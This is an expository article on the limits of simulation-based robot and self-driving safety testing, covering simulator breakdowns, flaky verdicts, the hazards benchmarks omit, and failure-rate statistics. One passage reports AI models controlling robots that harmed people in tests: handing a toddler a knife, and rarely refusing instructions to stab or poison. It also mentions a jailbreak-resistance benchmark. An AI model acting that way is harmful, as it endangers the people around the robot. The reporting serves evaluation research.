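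A reset returns the bodies to the model's reference position and sets the rest of the state to zero, including the clock. This is convenient for interactive experiments, but it can produce misleading results in a test program that doesn't check for the warning. The example loop in MuJoCo's documentation keeps stepping until the clock reaches ten seconds. If the physics broke down in the seventh second, the clock would return to zero and the loop would run for another ten seconds, starting from the reference position instead of the scenario's starting state. A test that checks only the final state could then pass a robot that had been falling when the simulation failed.

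*Alloy* (Gupta and Rohilla, 2026) describes a newer engine that records such failures. The open-source engine, from their company Argon Robotics, simulates robots together with cloth, cables, liquids and sand. It runs many copies of a scene at once, called worlds, and grades each one OK, DEGRADED or INVALID. The grade depends on checks for non-finite values, objects penetrating each other, excessive speed, energy jumps, and joints or memory buffers that exceed their limits. When a world becomes INVALID, Alloy returns it to a saved good state, normally the start of the current control period (10 ms, for example), and freezes it there while the other worlds continue. The user can then read which checks failed in each world and what change would fix the problem.

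Alloy also tries to correct some runs before they fail. Where two solvers exchange forces, such as one for a gripper and another for a towel, it tracks the energy that passes between them. If the amount is out of proportion, or the two solvers have different positions for the same objects, Alloy repeats that control period with a shorter time step. The first time this happens, it reruns only the affected world. If the problem keeps recurring, it shortens the step for the whole scene, so problems in one world can slow down all the others.

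The grades help only if the scoring program uses them. A rule that checked only whether a robot had fallen would count a frozen robot as safe, because it is still standing. In Gupta and Rohilla's own walking test, an INVALID run could not count as a success, but their rule did not cover DEGRADED runs. A four-legged robot met the conditions in 497 of 512 runs, and none of the walking runs was INVALID.

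All the evidence on Alloy comes from its makers, and most of it concerns gentle scenes. In their reliability test, they stacked ten blocks into a tower in each of 1,024 worlds and simulated five seconds. No block moved or sank by more than a centimetre in any world. This is a good result, but nothing hit the tower. Gupta and Rohilla don't report how often the grades miss a breakdown, or wrongly flag a sound run, when a robot falls down stairs or drives into someone.

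### How much the invalid runs could hide

Suppose a tester performs *n* runs, records *f* failures, and finds that *k* other runs were invalid. If the physics had held, some number *m* of those *k* runs would have ended in failure. Nobody knows *m*, but it must lie between 0 and *k*, so the failure rate in the sample must satisfy

$$\frac{f}{n} \;\le\; \frac{f+m}{n} \;\le\; \frac{f+k}{n}$$

Take 1,000 runs of the kitchen robot with 5 injuries and 30 invalid runs. The tester could report three quite different results:

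| Treatment of the 30 invalid runs | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 5 / 1,000 | 0.50% |
| Drop them | 5 / 970 | 0.52% |
| Count them as failures | 35 / 1,000 | 3.50% |

Dropping the invalid runs assumes that they would have produced injuries at the same rate as the valid ones. That is a poor assumption if violent motion caused the breakdowns. If just one in six of the 30 invalid runs had ended in an injury, the true injury rate for the sample would be 1%, almost double the reported rate. Replacing each invalid run with a fresh one has the same effect, and makes the missing runs harder to notice because the report still shows 1,000 completed runs.

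A larger batch does not by itself narrow the gap between the bounds, because the gap is *k*/*n*, the share of runs lost. With 100,000 runs, 500 injuries and 3,000 invalid runs, the bounds are still 0.5% and 3.5%. The tester has to reduce the share of runs lost. For instance, to show that fewer than 1% of the 1,000 runs would have ended in injury, a tester with 5 recorded injuries could have at most 4 invalid runs.

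Dropping invalid runs can also distort a comparison between robots. Suppose one robot injures someone in 5 of 1,000 runs with no breakdowns, while a rougher one has the 5 injuries and 30 breakdowns above. If the tester drops the invalid runs, the injury rates are 0.50% and 0.52%, and the robots look about equally safe. But if all 30 breakdowns would have ended in injury, the second robot's rate is 3.5%, seven times the first's.

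These bounds hold only if the tester has identified every invalid run and judged the others correctly. The tester also needs to know when the physics failed in each invalid run. If the robot struck a person before the failure, the tester should keep that injury in *f*. If the failure threw the spoon across the room and into a simulated person, the recorded injury is false, and if the tester counts it, the true rate could lie below *f*/*n*.

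Counting every invalid run as a failure gives a safe upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit can be too high to be useful, and it doesn't show what the robot would have done. Rerunning the invalid cases with a shorter time step to see how they end may be a better use of computing time. With unchanged settings, a deterministic engine would break down in the same way again.

### Driving tests that give different verdicts

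Some driving simulators, like several of the GPU simulators that Zhang and colleagues tested, do not produce the same result each time they run the same test. Software engineers call a test "flaky" when it can pass on one run and fail on another even though nobody has changed the test or the program.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) measured how much repeated runs differed in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a video-game engine. The researchers set up six short encounters at a T-junction and ran each one 1,000 times. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes with no automated driving software, so the differences had to come from the simulator or the computer. The researchers allowed a spread of 1 cm, which they considered small enough to tell a collision from a near miss.

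Encounters involving only pedestrians repeated almost perfectly. The largest standard deviation in position was 3 cm when two cars passed without touching, 31 cm when they collided, and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. In that last test, the positions of a second car not involved in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later.

The spread was larger when the computer was busy with other work. Chance and colleagues met their 1 cm limit by keeping the load at or below 75% and discarding everything after a collision, and they recommend that testers consider ending a run at that point. This makes the results more repeatable, but nobody then tests what follows the first impact, such as a second collision or a car that drives on over someone lying in the road. CARLA couldn't have shown the car driving over the person, because it removes the pedestrian from the scene after the collision.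 Filling a computer with parallel simulations saves money, but the extra load may make each one less repeatable.

A spread of some centimetres may not change whether a test passes, so Osikowicz and colleagues compared the test results themselves. They divided CARLA's 25 standard test routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each scenario ten times with the same driving program, controlling the program's own randomness. In 40 scenarios, or 31%, the number of safety violations differed between repeats. This figure overstates how often a test would switch between pass and fail, because it includes scenarios with, for example, one red-light violation in some runs and two in others. Collisions with other vehicles varied most, while collisions with pedestrians did not vary.

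In one repeated scenario, the car approached a four-way junction as a red car came towards it. On one run it crossed safely, on another it hit the red car, and on a third the two cars blocked each other until the simulation ended. On a fourth, the car got stuck, then tried to force its way through and hit both the red car and a motorcycle. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect the outcomes differed because rounding errors shifted the vehicles slightly and later events magnified the shift.

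They found no such variation in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, where all 200 scenarios gave identical results in ten repeats. But MetaDrive's scenarios have no pedestrians or cyclists, so a tester who switched to it for its repeatability would be unable to test some of the most important hazards. The researchers also used a different driving program in MetaDrive, and their CARLA result comes from an old version, 0.9.10.1. CARLA's developers claim that later versions repeat more reliably.

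In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured changes in the pass-or-fail verdict separately from changes in the scores behind it, such as the smallest distance to another car. They combined two simulators with several driving programs and ran every test ten times. Each combination had 1,000 tests, except with Transfuser, which had 100. Most combinations had four safety or performance requirements, and the last column of the table gives the share of verdicts that changed for the least stable requirement.

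| Simulator and driving program | Minutes per run | Tests with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1 | 1% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 5.6 | 6% |
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1.5 | 16% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 12 | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 2 | 74% |

The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driver. On an empty road, where the car only has to stay in its lane, almost every verdict was stable. With junctions, other vehicles and objects to avoid, the verdict on keeping a safe distance from other vehicles changed between repeated runs in three-quarters of the tests. A developer who checked repeatability only on the empty road could easily conclude that the simulator was reliable. The verdicts changed even though Amini and colleagues had fixed the random seeds and other settings they could control.

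### Discarding unstable tests or repeating them

Many researchers remove tests whose results don't repeat. Amini and colleagues report that Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues discarded such tests to avoid inaccurate results in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022). Birchler's team wanted to train a program to predict which lane-keeping tests would reveal a fault, and unreliable verdicts would have made poor training examples. Discarding tests is harder to justify when estimating a failure rate. If a tester discards 5% of cases, the rate for the original set is uncertain by up to five percentage points, as with invalid runs. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), researchers have proposed very few other remedies.

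The discarded tests probably include many near misses. If a car always clears a cyclist by two metres, a shift of a few centimetres won't change the verdict, but it can if the clearance is close to zero. Removing unstable cases therefore tends to leave the clearly safe and clearly unsafe ones, and to lose those where a small change in the real world could also cause a crash.

Amini and colleagues argue against discarding for another reason. They watched videos of 40 unstable CARLA tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the street vanished and left the car in mid-air. In 11 others, vehicles behaved erratically, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed modest differences in otherwise normal driving, such as a car that sometimes failed to move off when the light turned green. The researchers would exclude only the first case and investigate the rest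 as possible faults. Their sample is small and covers one simulator, and a video can't always show whether a spinning car has a bad controller or bad input from the simulator. Still, discarding all 40 as broken would have lost many plausible accidents.

An alternative is to run each test several times. Amini and colleagues ran each of their tests of the Pylot driving program once and found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, they found 66. Keeping the worst result helps find faults, but it does not give a failure rate. A test that fails in three of ten runs should add 0.3 to the expected number of failures, but this method adds 1. Even the 0.3 should be treated with caution, because it may depend on how busy the computer was, which is unrelated to how often the car would crash on a road.

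Ten repeats can also miss rare variation. In early trials by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical, and the other three deviated by about 10 cm. At that rate, ten repeats have only about a 3% chance of including a deviant run, so a tester would nearly always declare the scenario stable.

Repeating simulations quickly adds up to a lot of computing time. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten repeats each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of around 13 minutes for its CARLA scenarios. At that speed, ten repeats of 1,000 scenarios would occupy one machine for 90 days, enough time to run 10,000 different scenarios once each. In their research on flaky tests, Amini and colleagues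 left Transfuser out of later experiments because its runs took so long, although 40% of its tests had produced inconsistent verdicts on lane keeping.

A tester can save some of this time by repeating only the tests that seem likely to vary. Amini and colleagues trained programs to recognise unstable tests from their settings and the result of a single run. In three combinations of simulator and driving program, these programs detected at least 76% of the unstable tests. Using such predictions to decide when to stop repeating tests reduced the Pylot experiment to 3,631 runs, compared with 7,391 under a simpler stopping rule and 10,000 with ten repeats of every test. In the BeamNG town, the predictions did not reduce the number of runs compared with the simpler rule. The failures found by the selective approach were also somewhat less severe than those found with ten full repeats.

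Shortening a failed test can make the failure easier to reproduce. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) presents a method that removes parts of a failed test, such as stretches of a robot's route, and repeats what remains to see whether the same failure still occurs. The paper applies it to a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator and to software that assigns lifts to passengers. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added random variation without contributing to the fault. An engineer can then study a failure that might otherwise have looked like a glitch, but the original test must first fail at least once.

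## Which hazards robot safety tests include and which they leave out

Repeating a test cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator does not contain. Developers can include a hazard by simulating the physical event, such as a cup hitting the floor. They can also label part of the scene, so that a stove left on counts as a fire risk, or describe the danger in words to the robot's AI model without simulating it. Developers can cover many more hazards with labels and descriptions than with physics, but these tests mostly check the robot's plan and reveal little about what its body would do.

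### Six benchmarks compared

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides tasks that reward a robot for reaching a goal and penalise it for unsafe behaviour. The tasks penalise touching or moving a vase, whether or not the contact would have broken a real one, and entering a marked danger zone, although nothing in the zone could hurt anyone. *HASARD* (2025) notes that the hazards in earlier benchmarks of this kind stay still or follow fixed paths.

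Other developers use household scenes. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave AI planning programs 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, in a simulated home called AI2-THOR. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put 388 safety risks into 161 scenarios adapted from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 everyday activities that runs in a simulator called OmniGibson. BEHAVIOR-1K itself scores only whether the robot finishes the job, as Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) point out in *OopsieVerse*. Their own benchmark measures damage in 32 tasks, 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator that uses MuJoCo.

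Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks don't need a physics engine. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) turned hospital injury records into questions about safe behaviour. The records come from about 100 US emergency departments and cover some 500,000 injuries a year. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) added newer records, images and generated video for ASIMOV-2.0.

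| Benchmark | Engine or simulator | Materials | People | Hazards the simulator computes | Hazards present as labels or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | MuJoCo, Isaac Gym | Rigid bodies | None | Collisions, excessive speed | Danger zones, fragile vases |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | OmniGibson | Solid objects, liquids, heat | Not scored | None scored | None scored |
| SafeAgentBench | AI2-THOR | Solid objects; liquid as a property of its container | A category of harm | Drops, throws, collisions | Fire, electric shock, explosion, poisoning, slips |
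| IS-Bench | OmniGibson | Solid objects, liquids, heat | No human activity | Heating, cooling, flowing liquid | Fire, shock, falling objects, slips, blades |
| OopsieVerse | OmniGibson, MuJoCo | Solid objects; liquids and heat only in OmniGibson | None | Contact force, heat, contact with liquid | Damage, as a health score |
| ASIMOV, ASIMOV-2.0 | None | None | In injury reports, images and video | None | All |

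The table has no column for the time step because the main texts of SafeAgentBench, IS-Bench and OopsieVerse don't give one. SafeStage is an exception, reporting 120 steps per simulated second.

ASIMOV's hazards reflect what injures people, while those in a simulator-based benchmark partly reflect what the simulator can do. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose safety rules for the BEHAVIOR-1K scenes and told it to ignore risks that affect only the robot, such as falling over. GPT-4o worked from a picture, an object list and a task list, so it was unlikely to propose a hazard involving an object that wasn't there. They then removed risks that were "exceedingly rare or difficult to simulate", which left thirty rules. The two rules on tripping cover cleaning tools and open cabinets, and neither mentions a trailing cable.

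The simulator checks only 21 of the 30 rules. The other nine include drying a wet floor, handling glass gently and keeping blades away from people. Lu and colleagues found such rules hard to write as formal conditions, so they ask the AI model to name the risks before it starts and have another model grade the answer. The benchmark's score for completing a task safely excludes these nine rules.

A limit on force is easy to write as a rule. Fan and colleagues used a single limit of 200 newtons. In IS-Bench, however, the AI model chooses from 18 ready-made skills, such as "close", and cannot set how hard the robot pushes. A force rule there would test how the skills were programmed, not the model's decisions.

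SafeAgentBench relies even more on labels. It counts microwaving an egg as an explosion hazard, and it judges whether a task was carried out from the recorded states of objects or by having GPT-4 read the plan. Yin and colleagues added the GPT-4 method partly because the AI2-THOR simulator has no "wet" state, and partly because its unstable physics sometimes made objects hit the robot, which made sound plans fail. For 150 of the 450 hazardous tasks, GPT-4's judgment is the only check. GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 90% of the time, but its results can differ widely from the simulator's. One planning program carried out 51% of the detailed hazardous tasks according to the simulator and 68% according to GPT-4. For another, the figures were 60% and 38%.

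Text-only tests can also make a robot look safer than it is. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text but did much worse with the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the 30% rate is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real homes.

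Tests on real robots capture physical effects that text-based tests miss, but they can include only hazards that testers can stage safely. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, in which AI models controlling real robot arms received five kinds of dangerous instruction. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the company's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests how well robotics models resist attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. Both tests concern resistance to unsafe requests, which is a different skill from carrying out a harmless request gently.

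### Liquids, cloth and cables

OmniGibson represents water as particles, which lets Balaji and colleagues calculate water damage. At each time step they count the particles touching part of an object, $c$, and subtract damage from its health score when the count exceeds a threshold:

$$d_{\text{fluid}} = \Lambda_{\text{fluid}}\max(c - C_{\text{fluid}},\,0)$$

In one task, the robot pours water into a cup near a laptop. The threshold $C_{\text{fluid}}$ is low for a laptop and high for something waterproof, and $\Lambda_{\text{fluid}}$ sets how fast the damage builds up. The MuJoCo half of the benchmark has no equivalent task because the RoboCasa simulator doesn't represent fluids.

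In AI2-THOR, a robot "pours" by turning the container upside down. *SPOC* (2026), another household benchmark, criticises SafeAgentBench for letting robots clean an object or fill it with water without a tool. Filling a glass this way leaves out the risk of spilling water while carrying it to the glass.

None of this simulates how slippery a wet floor is. Developers could add a rough version with little extra computation, because contact solvers already use a coefficient of friction that could be lowered wherever the floor is wet. Choosing the coefficient is harder, since grip depends on the robot's feet, the tile and whatever is in the water. Aljalbout and colleagues note that such properties are hard to measure precisely and change over time, and that simulators usually ignore random variation in a surface or reduce it to simple noise. Wet-floor tests therefore mainly lack good measurements.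 A detailed simulation of the water film under a foot would take a lot of computation, but few safety tests would need one.

Cloth and cables take a lot of computing to simulate. A cable made of 100 linked segments can have up to 300 degrees of freedom for bending and twisting, compared with 36 for a whole humanoid robot. Both materials are also thin, so they can pass through other objects if the simulation's time step is too long. But existing software can simulate them. A comparison by Brown and colleagues lists soft-body support in five of nine physics engines, and Alloy simulates cloth, cables and liquids together.

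A safety test may also include cloth without simulating how it moves. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses an IS-Bench task in which the robot cooks tofu with a blanket nearby. The robot must move flammable things away before turning on the stove, so the test needs to track where the blanket is but not how it folds. A test of whether a sleeve catches on the robot's gripper, or a cable pulls a kettle off the counter, would need to simulate how the cloth or cable moves.

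### Human bodies and reactions

To simulate an injury, a developer must model how flesh deforms and how a person reacts. The soft tissue over bone varies in thickness and stiffness between people and between parts of the body. Engineers can divide this tissue into thousands of small connected pieces and compute how each one stretches, but this is far slower than the rigid-body methods most robot simulators use.

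Human reactions are harder to simulate because no adequate model of them exists, and a faster computer wouldn't provide one. Someone whose hand touches a moving arm might pull away, freeze, or grab the arm. Aljalbout and colleagues say human behaviour is difficult to model because it is complex, dependent on context and often irrational. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) adds that many of the most serious risks cannot be tested directly in the real world, which also limits the data available for building such a model.

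That doesn't explain why so many benchmarks have no people at all. Simulating a simple figure that walks through the kitchen on a fixed path takes little computation, and it would at least test whether the robot stops. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation changes only when the robot acts, and that people can create new dangers and interfere with the robot's work.

### Whether a simulator can predict the force on a hand

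ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification now incorporated into the robot safety standard ISO 10218:2025, covers robots that share a workspace with people. It limits the force and pressure a robot may apply to different parts of the body, with separate limits for brief impacts and for trapping. A manufacturer might hope to use simulation to check that a robot stays within these limits.

Suppose a robot arm hits someone's free hand at 1 metre per second. For this example, the arm acts like a 3 kg mass, the hand like a 0.6 kg mass, and the flesh like a spring with a stiffness *k* of 80,000 newtons per metre. These are round numbers for illustration and not values from the standard. Because the hand can move away, the collision behaves as if a single smaller mass were hitting a fixed spring:

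$$m = \frac{3 \times 0.6}{3 + 0.6} = 0.5\ \text{kg}$$

When the flesh is most compressed, the spring has absorbed all the energy of the two bodies' approach. Setting $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ equal to the spring's energy, $F^2/2k$, gives the peak force:

$$F = v\sqrt{mk} = 1 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 80{,}000} = 200\ \text{newtons}$$

The contact lasts $\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, or about 7.9 ms. At SafeStage's 120 steps per second, each step lasts 8.3 ms, so the whole collision could happen between two calculations.

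An engine that treats the bodies as perfectly rigid has no stiffness to work with. It calculates the impulse, meaning force multiplied by time, needed to stop the bodies moving into each other. Without a bounce, this is 0.5 kg × 1 m/s, or 0.5 newton-seconds. If the engine reports a force, it divides the impulse by the length of the time step:

| Time step | Reported force | Verdict with a 200-newton limit |
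|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 50 newtons | Pass |
| 1 ms | 500 newtons | Fail |
| 0.1 ms | 5,000 newtons | Fail |

The collision is the same in each row, but the reported force keeps growing as the time step gets shorter because a perfectly rigid collision takes no time. Shortening the time step usually makes a simulation more accurate, but it doesn't do so for this force. The engine can still correctly simulate how the arm and hand move afterwards.

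An engine with springy contacts can be more accurate, but only if the user enters the right stiffness. With the stiffness of steel, 10⁷ newtons per metre, the same formula predicts about 2,200 newtons, eleven times too much. MuJoCo doesn't derive the softness of its contacts from the material, so the result of a force test there depends partly on a software setting, unless someone has tuned the contact to match a real hand.

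A hand lying on a worktop cannot move away, so the full 3 kg of the arm presses on it and the peak force rises to about 490 newtons, even before the motors push any further. In a slow, steady squeeze, the force settles at whatever the motors supply. A rigid engine can calculate that fairly well without a model of flesh, but it needs an accurate model of the motors. Aljalbout and colleagues report that most simulators treat motors as responding instantly and perfectly, and leave out the current limits built into real motor drivers. A simulation could therefore overestimate or underestimate the force of a squeeze.

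Pressure depends on contact area as well as force. A force of 200 newtons produces 200 kilopascals through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, but 4,000 kilopascals through an edge of half a square centimetre. Physics engines that reduce contact to a few points don't provide the area needed to calculate pressure. Drake's method of computing pressure over a contact patch could provide it, if the user knows the stiffness of the objects in contact.

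So common contact models with their usual settings cannot reliably predict this force. A model with measured stiffness, a short time step and a realistic contact area might predict it for a single blow to a relaxed hand. This would take little extra computing, because the whole collision would last only about 80 time steps of 0.1 ms. But the tester lacks data on real hands and a set of measured collisions to check the model against. For this hazard, it may be simpler to have the real robot hit a spring with a force sensor behind it.

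### Wear, heat and falling battery voltage

A robot with a tired battery is weaker than its simulated twin. The greatest torque a motor can produce depends on the battery's voltage, which drops when the motors draw a large current. In the simplest model, the voltage under load is

$$V = V_0 - IR$$

where $V_0$ is the voltage at rest, $I$ the current and $R$ the battery's internal resistance. A 48-volt battery with a resistance of 0.1 ohms supplies only 42 volts at 60 amperes, which lowers the available torque by 12.5%. If the robot needs 90% of its full torque to hold a pot of soup, the arm begins to sag.

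This formula takes one multiplication and one subtraction per time step, so the amount of computation can hardly explain why batteries are missing. Aljalbout and colleagues say that developers rarely model batteries because their behaviour is very nonlinear and depends on their history. The resistance in the formula changes with temperature and age, and someone would have to measure it.

With use, a robot's gears loosen, its joints develop play, and heat affects its motors and sensors. Simulating all of two years' use would take far too much computation, but a tester can start a short run with a worn robot by loosening the joints and lowering the voltage. This requires measurements from old robots, which a company launching a new model doesn't have. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such effects as "often overlooked or simplified", so tests may sometimes omit them because nobody thought of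 them.

Most benchmarks also return the scene to its starting state after each run. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that these resets don't demonstrate physical recovery. The simulator restores a broken glass or a damaged robot arm to its original condition. During a run, OopsieVerse's health score does not alter the physics, so an arm that has lost most of its health points still lifts as much as before, unless the developer adds a rule that ends the run.

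### Breakage and fire

OopsieVerse handles breakage with another health calculation. It divides the contact forces on an object into $F_\parallel$, which acts along the direction in which the object is accelerating, and $F_\perp$, which acts across it. A knock mostly adds to $F_\parallel$, and a squeeze to $F_\perp$. The damage in each time step is then

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda_{\text{mech}}\max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - \mathcal{E}_{\text{mech}},\,0)$$

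The user chooses α and β to make the object more sensitive to knocks or squeezes. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{mech}}$ is the load the object can bear without damage, and $\Lambda_{\text{mech}}$ sets how quickly damage builds up above that load. Every object starts with 100 points, and in the training experiments a run was safe only if every object's score stayed above 95.

Suppose a glass can bear a load of 50, the robot squeezes it with a load of 70, and $\Lambda_{\text{mech}}$ is 0.01. The glass loses 0.2 points per time step and fails the test after 25 steps. Halving the time step would make it fail in half the simulated time, unless the user also halved $\Lambda_{\text{mech}}$. As with the force on a hand, a change that should only improve accuracy can alter the result of the safety test.

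Balaji and colleagues don't simulate cracks because the specialised programs that can do so need detailed material properties that robot simulators don't provide. They also describe calculating the exact loads as "computationally expensive and unnecessary for distinguishing safe from unsafe behaviors". Their approximation still requires someone to set the values for each object or part by hand, though they expect AI models to take over much of that work.

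A small test on a real robot supports the claim that exact loads are unnecessary, at least for training. The researchers trained one policy on all the demonstrations recorded without damage scores on the screen, and another on a set with the damaging demonstrations removed. The first policy behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 trials and the second in 3 of 20. But the researchers judged safety by visible events, such as a toppled bottle or water on a laptop, so the trials don't show that the health score predicts when a glass will crack.

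Counting damage as a failure can sharply lower a robot's success rate in a test. NVIDIA's GR00T policy opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so without recorded damage in only 4%. The 4% figure depends on the damage thresholds the researchers chose.

A health score also leaves out what happens after something breaks. To simulate a shattered glass, the engine would have to replace one object with dozens of small, sharp ones in the middle of a run, all of them touching the floor and each other. This would take a lot of computation, and sudden changes of this kind make a simulation break down. Testing whether a robot clears up broken glass would require such a simulation.

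A test can often detect a fire hazard from a simple label, such as whether a stove is on. IS-Bench counts a stove left on after cooking as a failure, and that judgment doesn't require simulating flames. OopsieVerse goes further by reading temperatures from OmniGibson, but the simulator stores only one temperature per object. It can't represent a pan with a hot base and a cool handle, so a test could not distinguish a robot that takes the handle from one that grabs the base. Simulating how a fire spreads would require data on how materials burn and how air moves through the room, and would matter mainly for testing how a robot responds to a fire that has already started.

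### How much computing cost explains

Computing power did not limit SafeAgentBench. Its simulator, AI2-THOR, needs so little that Yin and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ordinary processors. Even with more computing power, somebody would have had to program a "wet" state into the simulator. Lu and colleagues ran IS-Bench on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, in a simulator that already had liquids and heat, but they still relied on a language model for slippery floors.

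Labour is a common obstacle to adding hazards to a safety test. The damage calculations in OopsieVerse can in principle run on 1,000 BEHAVIOR-1K tasks and 360 RoboCasa tasks, but only where someone has supplied the values for the objects involved. For IS-Bench, people carried out and checked a safe plan in the simulator for each task. Every new hazard adds more of this work, regardless of the price of computing.

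Researchers also choose hazards out of habit. *SPOC* covers five household hazards, including fire, spilled fluids and object damage, citing the extensive earlier research on them. Reusing the same hazards makes results easier to compare, but it also repeats earlier omissions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that safety tests for robots remain concentrated in household simulators.

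A safety test can leave out a hazard because simulating it would take too much computation, even when the simulator just seems to lack a feature. Developers may leave things out of a simulator to make it faster, and a team that picks it for its speed inherits those omissions. Cloth, soft tissue and shattering glass clearly take a lot of computation to simulate, especially when a developer wants thousands of copies of a scene.

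Running more simulations can also partly make up for missing measurements, because a tester who doesn't know a value can try many. If the stiffness of the hand in the earlier example might be anywhere from 40,000 to 160,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is between about 140 and 280 newtons. With a limit of 200 newtons, the robot passes if the stiffness is at the low end of the range but fails if it is at the high end, and more runs can't determine the actual stiffness.

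## How many runs a computing budget buys and what they establish

A tester's computing budget limits the number of runs, which limits how low a failure rate the tester can claim. With enough runs, a tester can make a very strong claim about the simulated robot, but the claim about the real robot stops getting stronger after far fewer runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose the kitchen robot injures someone with probability *p* in a run drawn at random from the test set. It gets through one run safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean record of *n* runs became a 5% fluke:

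$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 runs without an injury is 0.03%. This means that a robot with a higher failure rate would complete that many runs without an injury less than 5% of the time, not that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

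Failures raise the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one injury, 6.3 with two, and 10.5 with five.

The rule also requires independent runs of one unchanged policy. Ten thousand repeats of the same scenario in a deterministic engine count as a single run. If a developer finds an injury, retrains the policy and tests again, the count goes back to zero. The new test also needs fresh scenarios, because retraining may have fitted the policy to the old ones.

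### How many miles a driverless car would need

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to automated vehicles by treating each mile as a run. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they match the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a match with the human rate of reported injuries, and the same fleet could drive them in two months.

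Those figures assume a perfect record. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, a tester would need to observe about 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if they are only 5% safer.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it from the exact probability of a record with no deaths. They used the Gaussian approximation for the figures in the billions, where they expected dozens of deaths.

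A more serious objection is that the calculation leaves out everything else known about the vehicle. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers who reworked the problem, argues that nobody would build such a vehicle without taking many precautions. Those precautions already give people some confidence in the vehicle, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to it.

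Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the kitchen robot's failure rate is 0.001%, but think there is a 10% chance that a design fault has raised it to 0.1%. A robot with the fault would complete 3,000 runs cleanly only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for one without it. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability of the fault falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The rule of three alone would show only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The stronger conclusion depends on the engineers' initial 90% estimate, which someone has to justify.

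Real driving has now nearly reached the RAND figure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't directly test the claim about deaths. The published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. Detecting a large improvement in a more common event takes far fewer miles than the billions Kalra and Paddock calculated for small improvements in a very rare one. An independent study found a smaller reduction in crashes, from 4.06 to 1.28 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

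The cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow, so 271 million miles in places such as Phoenix and Los Angeles are very weak evidence of how safely a driverless car would drive in Minneapolis in January.

### What 1,000 machine-hours buy

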